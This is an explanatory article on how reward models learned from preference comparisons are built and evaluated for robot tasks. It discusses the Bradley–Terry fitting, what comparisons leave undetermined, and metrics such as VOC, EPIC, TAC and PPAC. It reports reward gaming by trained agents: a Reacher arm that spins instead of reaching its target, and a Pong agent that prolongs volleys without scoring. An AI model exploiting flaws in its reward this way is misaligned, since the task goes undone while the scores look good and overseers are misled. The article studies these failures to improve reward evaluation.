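# Do reward models learned from preferences track task progress, and how do they fail?

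## What is a reward model learned from preferences, and what would it mean for it to track progress?

A reward model learned from preferences is a function, usually a neural network, that scores an agent's behaviour and is fitted to judgments of the form "this attempt is better than that one". The agent trains on those scores instead of a hand-written reward. A robot arm learning to open a drawer is a convenient example because anyone can see how far the drawer is open and a simulator can measure it. Most of the details below come from *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which trained a simulated arm on this task.

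At each step the arm is in some state. For the drawer task, the state is a list of 39 numbers covering the gripper's position and whether it is open, the position and orientation of the objects in the scene, and the position of the goal. The arm then takes an action, which here is four numbers, three for movement in space and one for the torque on the fingers. Training improves the policy, which is the rule that turns states into actions. One attempt produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment. Every step also brings a reward, r. The return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ a little below 1 that shrinks later rewards, which gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected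 return, so in principle the reward is the only part of this setup that specifies the task.

The drawer task comes from MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks that includes a reward function for each task. If an experimenter hides that function from the reward model and uses it only to define the task, it is the true reward. Task progress is how far the drawer has come out. The true reward can differ from task progress. For example, in another MetaWorld task, sweeping a cube into a hole, the supplied reward includes a term for grasping the cube, although the arm can push the cube in without grasping it.

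### The training loop

Most later work follows the pattern set by *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides it into four phases that repeat: trajectory collection, preference elicitation, reward inference and policy optimisation. The steps below apply these phases to the drawer, with the second phase split in two.

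1. The policy, random at first, makes some attempts at the drawer, and the program stores what happened. Wang and colleagues store a camera image of every step.
2. The program draws pairs from the store and shows them to a labeller. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of one to two seconds each. Wang and colleagues showed two single images to a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text as input, together with the goal "to open the drawer".
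3. The labeller gives a preference label, a judgment of which item is better. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and threw out pairs that people could not compare. Wang and colleagues threw out every pair for which the VLM returned no preference.
4. An optimiser adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict the labels collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the rewards that the model now gives, makes new attempts, and the cycle starts again. Wang and colleagues also rescore all the stored experience after each update, so that the policy does not go on learning from outdated rewards.

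In the drawer experiment, the VLM answered 40 queries after every 4,000 steps of the arm, up to 20,000 queries in total. People are slower and more expensive, but the method can work with few of their answers. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare each pair, and on eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

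Repeating the cycle matters because an improving policy reaches new states, unlike any the labeller has judged. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning, training on the video game Pong sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, which led to extremely long volleys.

### From a comparison to a reward

Step 4 needs a link between rewards, which are numbers attached to steps, and labels, which are verdicts on pairs. Write R(A) for the sum of the model's rewards over segment A. The usual assumption is that the labeller prefers A to B with probability

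P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

In an invented example, two segments have three steps each. In segment A, the gripper pulls the drawer steadily, and the reward model currently gives the steps 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a total of 1.5. In segment B, the gripper slips off the handle, and the steps get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, a total of 0.5. A's total is 1.0 higher, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73.

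The cross-entropy loss measures how badly such predictions fit the labels. For one pair it is

loss = −[μ · ln P(A over B) + (1 − μ) · ln P(B over A)],

where μ is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and one half for a tie. If the label is A, the loss for our pair is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the label is B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The optimiser adds up the loss over all stored pairs and changes the network's weights to bring the total down. With the label A, that means widening the gap between the two sums. At a gap of 3 the prediction would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05, with little left to gain.

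The share of labellers who prefer one clip to another determines the fitted gap between the clips' rewards. If 73 in 100 labellers choose clip A, the best-fitting gap is 1.0; if 95 in 100 do, it is 2.9. If all of them do, every finite gap is too small, and the labels determine only which clip ranks higher. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this more generally. With unlimited data, comparisons whose errors follow the formula determine the sizes of reward differences, while comparisons without errors determine only which clip has the larger total reward. Errors therefore help to recover the sizes, but only if labellers err in exactly the way the formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues did not rely on labellers erring this way. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random,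 because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) take the more cautious view that the values are meaningful only for ranking items like those in the training comparisons. That view seems safer when the model is trained on a few thousand labels from real people or a VLM. The formula also assumes that people judge a segment by the rewards inside it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue instead that preferences reflect regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones.

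### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to the reward of every step raises segment A's sum to 31.5 and segment B's to 30.5. The gap is still 1.0, so the probability and the loss don't change. Knox and colleagues give the general argument that adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the segment's length to each sum, and these additions cancel when the segments are equally long. No number of comparisons between segments of equal length can therefore determine c. A reward model might give 0.2 to a barely open drawer and 0.8 to a half-open one, or 10.2 and 10.8, or −9.8 and −9.2, and all three versions would fit the labels equally well. Zero therefore has no special meaning on this scale, and a negative reward doesn't mean that the arm is doing harm. Because the constant is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and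 a fixed spread. This convention adds no information about the task.

The constant cancels only because A and B are equally long. If B had lasted five steps, adding 10 per step would have changed the gap by −20 and reversed the prediction. Skalse and colleagues show that an unlimited supply of noisy comparisons between fragments of any length would determine the reward of every possible step. The usual training set-up does not include such comparisons, so it leaves the constant undetermined. The constant is harmless if all attempts last equally long, but it can change which behaviour is best if an attempt can end early.

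The label also doesn't show which steps made A better than B. A's total reward of 1.5 could come from step rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, as above, from 0.5 three times, or from 1.5 on the first step and 0 on the other two, and all of these predict the label equally well. The slope of the loss is the same (−0.27 in our example) for each of A's three step rewards, so training on the label pushes up the rewards for the approach, the grasp and the pull alike.

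Comparisons across many segments help the model separate steps that advance the task from steps that don't. A gripper hovering near the handle appears in both winning and losing segments, so training raises and lowers its score by roughly equal amounts. A moving drawer appears mostly in winning segments, so its score rises. The score for a single step is therefore an inference from many overlapping comparisons. Because the network tends to give similar scores to similar states, credit can also spread to neighbouring steps that did nothing for the task. This spread can help. Christiano and colleagues trained agents using 1,400 labels from a program that compared true rewards, and these agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward itself. They tentatively suggest that the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

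Shorter segments leave less to infer about which frames made a segment preferable, but they require more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the model more per clip but less per frame, and that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. Wang and colleagues used single images, which was practical because a VLM did the labelling. They also made the arm transparent in these images so that the VLM would attend to the object. A reward model trained on such images can score the state of the drawer but not the gripper's progress towards the handle, and in the experiments the gripper started close to the drawer.

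At the other extreme, the labeller compares complete trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot distinguish a reward from one altered by potential-based shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is any score for states that is the same for all starting states. In the idealised setting of the proof, where trajectories never end, the intermediate terms cancel and every trajectory's total changes by the same amount, so the ranking of trajectories and the best policy stay the same. But the reward at each step can change. Suppose Φ is minus the distance the drawer is open. Each centimetre of pull now brings a penalty, which is offset by small additions to the reward for as long as the drawer stays open. The reward can therefore drop as the drawer moves. A reward model can thus rank whole trajectories correctly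 and imply the right policy without its reward rising as the task progresses.

### Four meanings of "tracking progress"

That example already suggests that "the reward tracks progress" is several claims under one name. For the drawer they are:

- Of several finished attempts, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that left the drawer further open.
- Along a successful attempt, the reward rises as the drawer comes out.
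- When the drawer slides back, the reward falls.
- A policy that trains on the reward learns to open the drawer.

A stopwatch would do well on a test of whether the score rises during successful attempts, because its reading always goes up, even while the drawer slides shut. Liang and colleagues similarly object that any score that rises with time passes a common test, which checks whether a model scores the later frames of successful demonstrations higher. A model that outputs zero until the last frame, and then outputs how far the drawer is open, would rank finished attempts perfectly but show no rise along the way.

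Real reward models can also rank finished attempts well but miss setbacks. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including RoboReward, a robot reward model trained on grades from 1 to 5 for whole episodes rather than on comparisons. When they ranked the attempts by RoboReward's final scores, the top tenth contained about twice the share of fully completed attempts that a random pick would. But its 4-billion-parameter version caught only 4.4% of the moments at which the task went backwards. Its F1 score for falls, which combines the share of falls caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.072 out of 1, the lowest of any specialised model in the comparison. Five grades are too coarse to register most changes. This hardly matters for choosing good recordings, which requires only the order of finished attempts. It matters more for a policy in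 training, which spends much of its time in half-finished and botched states and learns from the scores it gets there.

Wang and colleagues report nearly the reverse for the drawer. Along an expert's successful attempt, their learned reward peaked where the drawer was furthest out, but it was noisy, with many local dips. The policy still learned the task as well as one trained on labels derived from MetaWorld's own reward. In the cube-sweeping task, the learned reward did not even peak at the point of greatest progress, yet the policy outperformed its counterpart. A noisy reward can evidently be good enough to learn from. But a policy's success is weak evidence that the reward followed the task closely because, as Liang and colleagues point out, success also depends on the learning algorithm and the control system.

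A reward model can rank attempts accurately and still train a policy that fails at the task. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to 52,326 comparisons of whole trajectories in Reacher, a simulated task in which an arm must bring its tip to a target. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward. On pairs held back from training, the model picked the better trajectory 96.6% of the time. But a policy trained on the model's reward reached the target in only 10% of attempts, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast. To check whether poor optimisation was the cause, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward. The spinning policy got 45.0 and the one that reached the target got 3.4,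 which suggests that the fault was in the learned reward.

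## How is a learned reward compared with true progress?

Most studies compare a learned reward with a hand-written reward function, a physical measurement of the task, or a person's judgment of the attempts. These standards can disagree, so a learned reward can look accurate by one and poor by another.

### Choosing the standard

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) measured how often a hand-written reward agreed with a human annotator. They trained a small drone to fly powerloops, which are continuous loops in a vertical plane. The reward increased with the drone's speed along a target circle and included penalties for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky commands. The annotator compared 1,000 pairs of short simulated clips and judged 76 of them ties. On the other 924 pairs, the annotator and the reward favoured the same clip 561 times, or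 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the hand-written reward. Observers judge smoothness, timing and the overall impression of a manoeuvre, which are hard to express as a sum of terms for single steps. The annotator had designed the hand-written reward, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the disagreement. Other explanations are possible. There was only one annotator, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed with each other. The annotator could not see control quantities such as body rates, although the reward penalised jerky commands. Several copies of the learned reward disagreed on a large share of the pairs, and such pairs are probably harder to judge than random ones. The 60.7% figure may therefore not hold for other rewards, annotators or selections of clips.

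The choice of standard also affects how to interpret the study's main result. A policy trained on labels from the hand-written reward scored 88.4% as high as one trained directly on that reward, but both scores were calculated with that same reward. Merk and colleagues assumed no true reward for the policy trained on human labels. The annotator chose which version to deploy, and that version flew the loop on a real drone.

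Physical progress is less open to dispute when the task is to move an object. For their MetaWorld tasks, Wang and colleagues measured how far the drawer had come out, how far a football was from the goal, and how far a cube was from the hole. They kept these measurements separate from MetaWorld's own reward, which they describe as a shaped version of task progress. But one of their analyses uses both, sorting image pairs by their difference in physical progress while counting a label from the vision-language model as correct if it matches MetaWorld's reward. Where the two standards differ, as they do for grasping the cube, a label can match physical progress and still be counted as wrong.

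### Curves along an expert attempt

The most direct comparison takes a recording of a successful attempt, runs the reward model on every frame, and plots the result next to true progress. Because the zero and the scale of a learned reward are arbitrary, Wang and colleagues rescaled both curves to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled reward = (reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward).

Plotting the learned reward over an expert's attempt shows where the reward dips or peaks, which a single summary number cannot do. But an expert's attempt contains few of the clumsy states that a policy visits early in training, so the plot shows little about the reward in those states. Wang and colleagues also averaged the curves of three reward models trained from different random seeds. Averaging can hide dips that occur in only one model, and those dips matter because a policy normally trains on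 a single model.

Rescaling also discards the absolute size of the differences between rewards. Suppose a robot lifts a cup, drops it and lifts it again, and true progress over six frames is 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. A reward model gives the frames 0.500, 0.503, 0.506, 0.502, 0.506 and 0.510. Rescaling subtracts the lowest value, 0.500, and divides by the range, 0.010, so the second frame becomes 0.003 / 0.010 = 0.3 and the third becomes 0.6. The rescaled rewards match true progress exactly, although the original rewards varied by only 0.010.

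A small range does not by itself change the best policy, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number has no effect on which policy is best. It matters when other influences on training are similar in size or larger. If the model's typical error on a frame is 0.005, that error is larger than the 0.004 drop in this reward when the cup fell. An effort penalty of 0.01 would cancel the entire gain from lifting the cup. Rescaling can also hide changes in reward. If one frame gets a freak value of 5, the other five frames look flat on the plot. Printing the original range next to the curve would reveal both problems.

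### Value-order correlation

Value-order correlation (VOC) replaces the plot with one number. It is the correlation between the scores for the frames and the order of the frames in time. In the Pearson form that Liang and colleagues use, with vₜ for the score of frame t and bars for averages, it is

VOC = Σ(t − t̄)(vₜ − v̄) / √[Σ(t − t̄)² · Σ(vₜ − v̄)²].

The appeal of VOC is that it needs no labels and no measurement of progress. A collection of successful videos is enough.

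For the cup, a score that only counts time gives the frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so its VOC is 1.0. A score equal to true progress averages 0.45, and its VOC is 2.75 / √(17.5 × 0.635), or about 0.82. The perfect score has the lower VOC because it drops when the cup falls. Using ranks instead of raw values doesn't help, since the perfect score then gets 0.78 and the time score still gets 1.0.

Liang and colleagues ran this control on their benchmark of real robot videos. A score based only on elapsed time had a VOC of 1.000, higher than any of the evaluators they tested, but detected no falls. They averaged VOC over successful attempts only, where time and progress mostly rise together. VOC makes little sense on failed attempts. If the cup is dropped for good and progress runs 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, a score that matches progress exactly has a VOC of −0.29.

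Where progress can be measured, replacing time with true progress in the formula is an obvious but limited repair. Correlation is symmetric, so elapsed time also has a correlation of 0.82 with true progress on the original attempt. A score that misses the drop entirely can still correlate well with true progress, because progress rises during most of the attempt. A separate count of how many drops a model detects is more informative about this failure.

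VOC can also give a useful reward a low score. Suppose the robot's reward at each step is the change in progress, and the rewards over five steps are 0.3, 0.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. They add up to the full 1.0 of progress, but their correlation with time is only 0.14. VOC suits scores that describe a state, so rewards for individual steps should be summed cumulatively before VOC is computed.

### Held-out preference accuracy

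An experimenter can test a reward model trained on comparisons by keeping some labelled pairs out of training and counting how often the model gives the higher total reward to the item the labeller chose. Random guessing would score 50%. The test requires labels but no true reward, so it works even for tasks where nobody can measure true progress.

Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Wang and colleagues found that the VLM's labels were generally more accurate when two images differed more in task progress, and a reward model is likely to show the same pattern. A test set full of finished and barely started attempts will produce a high accuracy, which is little evidence that the model orders neighbouring states correctly. In the cup example, the six frames form 15 pairs, including one tie between two frames with a progress of 0.6. The clock orders 12 of the other 14 pairs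 correctly, an accuracy of 86%. Its two errors are the pairs in which the dropped cup comes later but is lower.

| Score for the six frames | VOC | Correlation with true progress | Pairs in the right order | Falls when the cup drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 12 of 14 | No |
| True progress: 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 14 of 14 | Yes |
| Nearly flat: 0.500, 0.503, 0.506, 0.502, 0.506, 0.510 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 14 of 14 | Yes |

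The last two rows are identical because no column depends on the reward's scale, but the cross-entropy loss on held-out pairs does. The nearly flat reward has a gap of 0.01 between the first and last frames. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives a probability of 0.5025 and a loss of 0.69, the same to two decimals as for a coin flip. A gap of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.31. Reporting the held-out loss next to the accuracy would therefore reveal a reward that orders everything correctly but assigns nearly equal values.

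Held-out labels usually come from the same labeller as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of mistakes. If a VLM tends to prefer brightly lit images, a reward model that learns this preference will score higher on the held-out labels than one that ignores lighting. If one label in ten is wrong at random, even a perfect reward model will score about 90%. The held-out pairs also cover only the kind of behaviour that produced them, so the Reacher model of Tien and colleagues could score well on them and still train an arm to spin.

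### The EPIC distance

When the true reward is available, an experimenter can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is a poor method because potential-based shaping can change the reward for every step without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in 2021 to avoid this problem. EPIC removes shaping from both rewards, then measures how well the results correlate over a fixed distribution of transitions (steps from state s through action a to the next state s′), as Wang, Ou and colleagues explain in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026).

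The removal of shaping replaces each reward R with its canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently, with S and S′ from the same distribution. The added terms estimate the average reward for transitions from s′, from s and overall, and correct for it. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes the average by the opposite amount, so the canonical form stays the same. A constant added to every reward also cancels.

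The second step takes many transitions, computes both canonical rewards for each, and finds their Pearson correlation ρ. The distance is

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Shaping a reward, adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

A version of the cup example with only two states, low and high, shows the effect of this. The true reward is 1 whenever the cup ends a step high and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, and add shaping with Φ = 0 for low and Φ = −2 for high. Lifting the cup now earns −0.8, dropping it earns 2, holding it high earns 1.2, and leaving it low earns 0. With all four transitions weighted equally, the raw rewards have a correlation of −0.37. Yet both rewards have the same canonical form, 0.5 for steps that end high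 and −0.5 for steps that end low, so the EPIC distance is zero. Zero is the right distance if the task never ends, because lifting the cup and holding it high then earns a discounted total of 10 under either reward. But the shaped reward is positive for dropping the cup and negative for lifting it, so a distance of zero does not guarantee that the reward rises when the task advances.

EPIC would also discard some useful rewards when attempts end after a fixed time. If Φ is the cup's progress, the reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is pure shaping, so its canonical form is zero everywhere, the same as for a constant reward. That is right for an endless attempt. Over six frames, however, the discounted rewards add up to the discounted final progress minus the initial progress, which is a sensible reward for lifting a cup.

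The choice of transitions, or coverage distribution, also affects the result. For example, a learned reward for the two-state cup might be correct except that it also gives 1 for a drop. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.24 if the four transitions have equal weight, and 0.17 if the coverage distribution contains no drops and weights the other three equally. Both distances look small, even though an agent that lifts and drops the cup forever gets as much of the learned reward as one that holds it up. According to Tien and colleagues, Gleave and colleagues propose switching between an expert policy and a random one to cover the states well. This gives some weight to a clumsy agent's errors, but a policy in training can still reach states that neither of those policies visits.

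Another problem is that the canonical form draws states independently, so it can pair states that no single step connects, such as a cup on the table and the same cup on a high shelf. A learned network still assigns a reward to such an impossible step, but no training data constrains that value. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), a successor from 2022, uses a model of the task's dynamics to restrict the comparison to transitions that can happen. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), from 2024, generalises EPIC and DARD into one family of distances and, according to Wang, Ou and colleagues, has better theoretical guarantees. All of these distances require the true reward, so they can be used only in experiments where someone has written it down and hidden it from the learner. Wang, Ou and colleagues object that people who need to learn a reward don't have the true one.

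### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) uses a person's preferences as its standard instead. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, describe how it works. A person compares pairs of trajectories. The candidate reward function then gives each trajectory a discounted return, and the higher return counts as its preference. Let P be the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they choose opposite sides. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the pairs tied only for the person. Then

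TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 86% becomes 0.71. For the drone labels, with P = 561, Q = 363, X₀ = 0 and Y₀ = 76, the formula gives about 0.21.

TAC scores a reward function together with a discount factor, while plain accuracy compares undiscounted sums. Suppose one trajectory earns 10 after a hundred steps and another earns 4 immediately. With γ = 0.99, the first is worth about 3.7 and ranks below the second. With γ = 0.999, it is worth about 9 and ranks above it. The same reward function can therefore match a person's preference under one discount factor and contradict it under another.

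Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with people who write rewards by hand. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. All of them saw the returns for 15 pairs of clips and knew which clip an expert preferred. Six also saw the TAC score after each adjustment. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The participants who saw the score also reported a lower workload.

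The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. In a group of five, one complete success and four complete failures would produce a mean of 20% with a standard error of 20 points. Participants could also have worked out the information in the score from the returns they were given. The study supports the claim that a summary number helps people tune weights, but it did not test whether TAC can identify a good reward model among several learned by a network.

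Muslimani and colleagues also turned TAC into a training objective, Soft-TAC. For each pair, it multiplies the difference between the two returns by a sensitivity α and passes the result through the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. The loss for one pair therefore cannot exceed 2, whereas the cross-entropy loss is about 10 when the model ranks a pair wrongly by a return gap of 10. This limits how much a few badly mislabelled pairs can distort the model. Reward models trained with Soft-TAC matched or outperformed models trained with cross-entropy on Lunar Lander and two other simulated tasks. But once TAC is the training objective, a high TAC on the training pairs is no longer independent evidence that the reward is good.

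### An objection to TAC and an alternative

Wang, Ou and colleagues argue that pairwise agreement is too coarse to separate good reward models from mediocre ones. They propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) as an alternative. To compute it, they start from pairs of a preferred and a rejected trajectory that share an initial state, create a series of policies from bad to good, and check whether a reward model ranks the policies in that order.

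1. From the preferred trajectories, an algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving like the expert.
2. A second network learns to imitate the rejected trajectories. This is the lowest rung of the ladder.
3. Each update multiplies the probability of an action by exp(Â / α), where Â is the action's Q minus the average Q of the policy's actions in that state, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With two equally likely actions whose Q values are 2 and 0, and α = 1, the better action goes from 50% to 88% and then to 98%.
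4. The experimenter selects K policies, spaced roughly evenly by estimated value, and runs each of them from the initial states in the data.
5. The candidate reward model scores these runs, which ranks the policies. PPAC is Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the order of the ladder, averaged over the initial states.

The correlation is 0.9 if a reward model swaps two neighbours on a ladder of five, and −1 if the model reverses the whole ladder. Potential-based shaping does not affect PPAC in tasks that never end.

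For the test, Wang, Ou and colleagues built five rewards of known quality for two tasks: the true reward, a shaped version of it, two versions with a bonus for an unrelated second goal, and an uninformative reward. In DoorKey, an agent in a grid world must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner must move forward. Each cell below gives the DoorKey result first, then the HalfCheetah result.

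| Reward | STARC distance (lower is better) | TAC | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 / 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Shaped version | 1.32 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.66 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.73 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | 1.60 / 1.89 | −1.00 / −1.00 | −0.94 / −0.93 |

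TAC gave the same perfect score to four of the five rewards, including both that encourage the wrong goal, while PPAC distinguished between them. This is partly because each pair compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained one, and a bonus for a side goal was too small to reverse the ranking in such an easy comparison. TAC might have done better on closer pairs. PPAC has the advantage of creating those closer comparisons from the data it has.

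STARC gave the shaped HalfCheetah reward a larger distance from the true reward than it gave the reward with a small second goal, although shaping should not affect the distance. Wang, Ou and colleagues see this as a weakness of STARC. The result could also come from errors in estimating the canonical form from samples, since shaping provably has no effect when the averages are exact.

In the last row, the score near −1 for DoorKey probably arises because an attempt ends at the goal. If the constant reward is positive, a better agent collects it for fewer steps, so its total is lower and the ranking is reversed, even though a constant reward contains no preference for bad behaviour. The score near −1 for HalfCheetah is harder to explain, since a random reward should be as likely to agree with the ladder as to reverse it.

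PPAC's finer scale depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one expert who is optimal under the true reward. In ordinary preference data, the winner of a pair is often only the better of two poor attempts, and the same attempt can win one pair and lose the next. Wang, Ou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee of steady improvement no longer holds when limited data make the estimate of Q unreliable, and that a high score validates a reward only for behaviour that the trajectories cover. PPAC also requires a simulator, or a robot that someone can repeatedly return to the same initial states. All five rewards in the test were constructed by hand, so the results do not yet show how PPAC performs on networks trained from preferences.

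### The return of a policy trained on the reward

The traditional test is to train a policy on the learned reward and then measure the policy's success rate or its return under the true reward. This is the most direct measure of whether a reward model serves its purpose. It also covers the states that the policy reaches, which a fixed set of videos or transitions may lack.

Testing a learned reward by training an agent on it takes a lot of compute, because every candidate reward needs its own training runs. The result also depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Wang, Ou and colleagues point out that unstable training or badly chosen settings can make a good reward look poor, and that a flawed reward can look strong when the agent exploits its errors to collect a high return. The second problem applies if the experimenter measures return with the learned reward. Return under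 the true reward would normally fall when the agent exploits such errors.

Tien and colleagues used the learned reward for Reacher to score both the failed policy and a policy trained on the true reward. This comparison helps show whether the learned reward or the training is at fault. The failed policy scored higher, which pointed to a fault in the learned reward. If it had scored lower, training would have failed to find a policy that was better under the learned reward. When there is no true reward to train on, a recording of a competent attempt can be used for the comparison.

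Random variation between runs can be large enough to hide the difference between two rewards. Merk and colleagues trained policies directly on their hand-written drone reward with three random seeds, and the best scores averaged 432 with a standard deviation of 191. Policies trained by a standard preference-based method averaged 239, with a standard deviation of 158. The gap of 193 between the averages is about as large as the standard deviation among runs trained on the hand-written reward.

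## Does the learned reward rise as a successful attempt advances?

In the few tasks where researchers have plotted the learned reward alongside task progress, the reward usually rises over a successful attempt but often dips from one step to the next. The most detailed comparison comes from RL-VLM-F, the method Wang and colleagues used in the drawer experiment.

### How RL-VLM-F turns images into a reward

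Wang and colleagues wanted a reward that required only camera images of the agent and a sentence describing the goal. They asked a VLM to compare images rather than score each one from 0 to 1, because they considered such scores noisy and inconsistent.

Wang and colleagues query the VLM in two stages. They first give it both images and ask what each one shows and whether one achieves the goal better. They then give it that answer and ask for one number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the answer is unsure or identifies no difference. Only the goal changes in the prompts from task to task. When they asked for the number directly, the policies did worse on three of the four tasks they tried.

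The reward model is an ensemble of three image networks fitted to these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each network ends in a tanh function, which keeps its reward between −1 and 1. The rewards for two images therefore differ by at most 2, which limits the predicted preference probability to 0.88. This stops the optimiser from widening the difference indefinitely when all the labels agree. It can also flatten the reward near both limits, so equal amounts of progress may not produce equal increases in reward.

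The policy takes numerical states as input, not the images, and learns with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its settings are the same for every method compared, so differences in performance should come from the rewards.

| Task | What the agent must do | Maximum number of VLM queries |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 10,000 |
| Open Drawer | Pull out a drawer | 20,000 |
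| Soccer | Push a ball into a goal | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | Sweep a cube into a hole | 20,000 |
| Fold Cloth | Fold a cloth diagonally | 500 |
| Straighten Rope | Straighten a rope from a random shape | 12,000 |
| Pass Water | Move a glass of water without spilling | 12,000 |

Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini-Pro to label the images for six of these tasks. It performed poorly on the cloth task, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4V for that one, but a usage quota limited them to a small number of queries.

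Wang and colleagues compared RL-VLM-F with five alternatives. In VLM Score, the VLM scores single images from 0 to 1 and a network learns to predict the scores. CLIP Score and BLIP-2 Score use pretrained image-text models to measure the similarity between the image and the goal sentence, which serves as the reward. RoboCLIP compares a video of the whole attempt with the sentence, and they ran it only on the three MetaWorld tasks (the drawer, the ball and the cube). In the fifth, the benchmark's own reward function determines which image is labeled better. In theory, these labels should give the best result that training on comparisons can reach.

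Policies trained with RL-VLM-F outperformed the first four alternatives on every task. They also matched or beat the policies trained on the benchmark's labels, except on Fold Cloth. The CLIP and BLIP-2 scores were good enough only for CartPole, the easiest task.

### The reward along an expert's attempt

For the three MetaWorld tasks, Wang and colleagues also plotted the learned reward along an expert's attempt that fully solved the task. Progress is again measured by how far the drawer is open, or by the negative distance between the ball or cube and its target, which rises as the object approaches. Each plot averages three reward models and uses rescaled values, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

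In all three tasks, RL-VLM-F's reward, which is learned from comparisons, followed progress better than the reward learned from raw scores, which stayed at zero throughout Open Drawer. The CLIP and BLIP-2 scores were generally noisy, and RL-VLM-F's reward also had many dips. It peaked at the point of greatest progress in Soccer and Open Drawer, but not in Sweep Into.

How RL-VLM-F chooses pairs probably explains some of the noise. It draws two images at random from all the agent's attempts, so it seldom compares neighbouring frames of the same attempt. When two images are nearly identical, the VLM often returns no preference, and RL-VLM-F leaves the pair out of training. The labels therefore determine the broad order of the images much better than the order of neighbouring frames.

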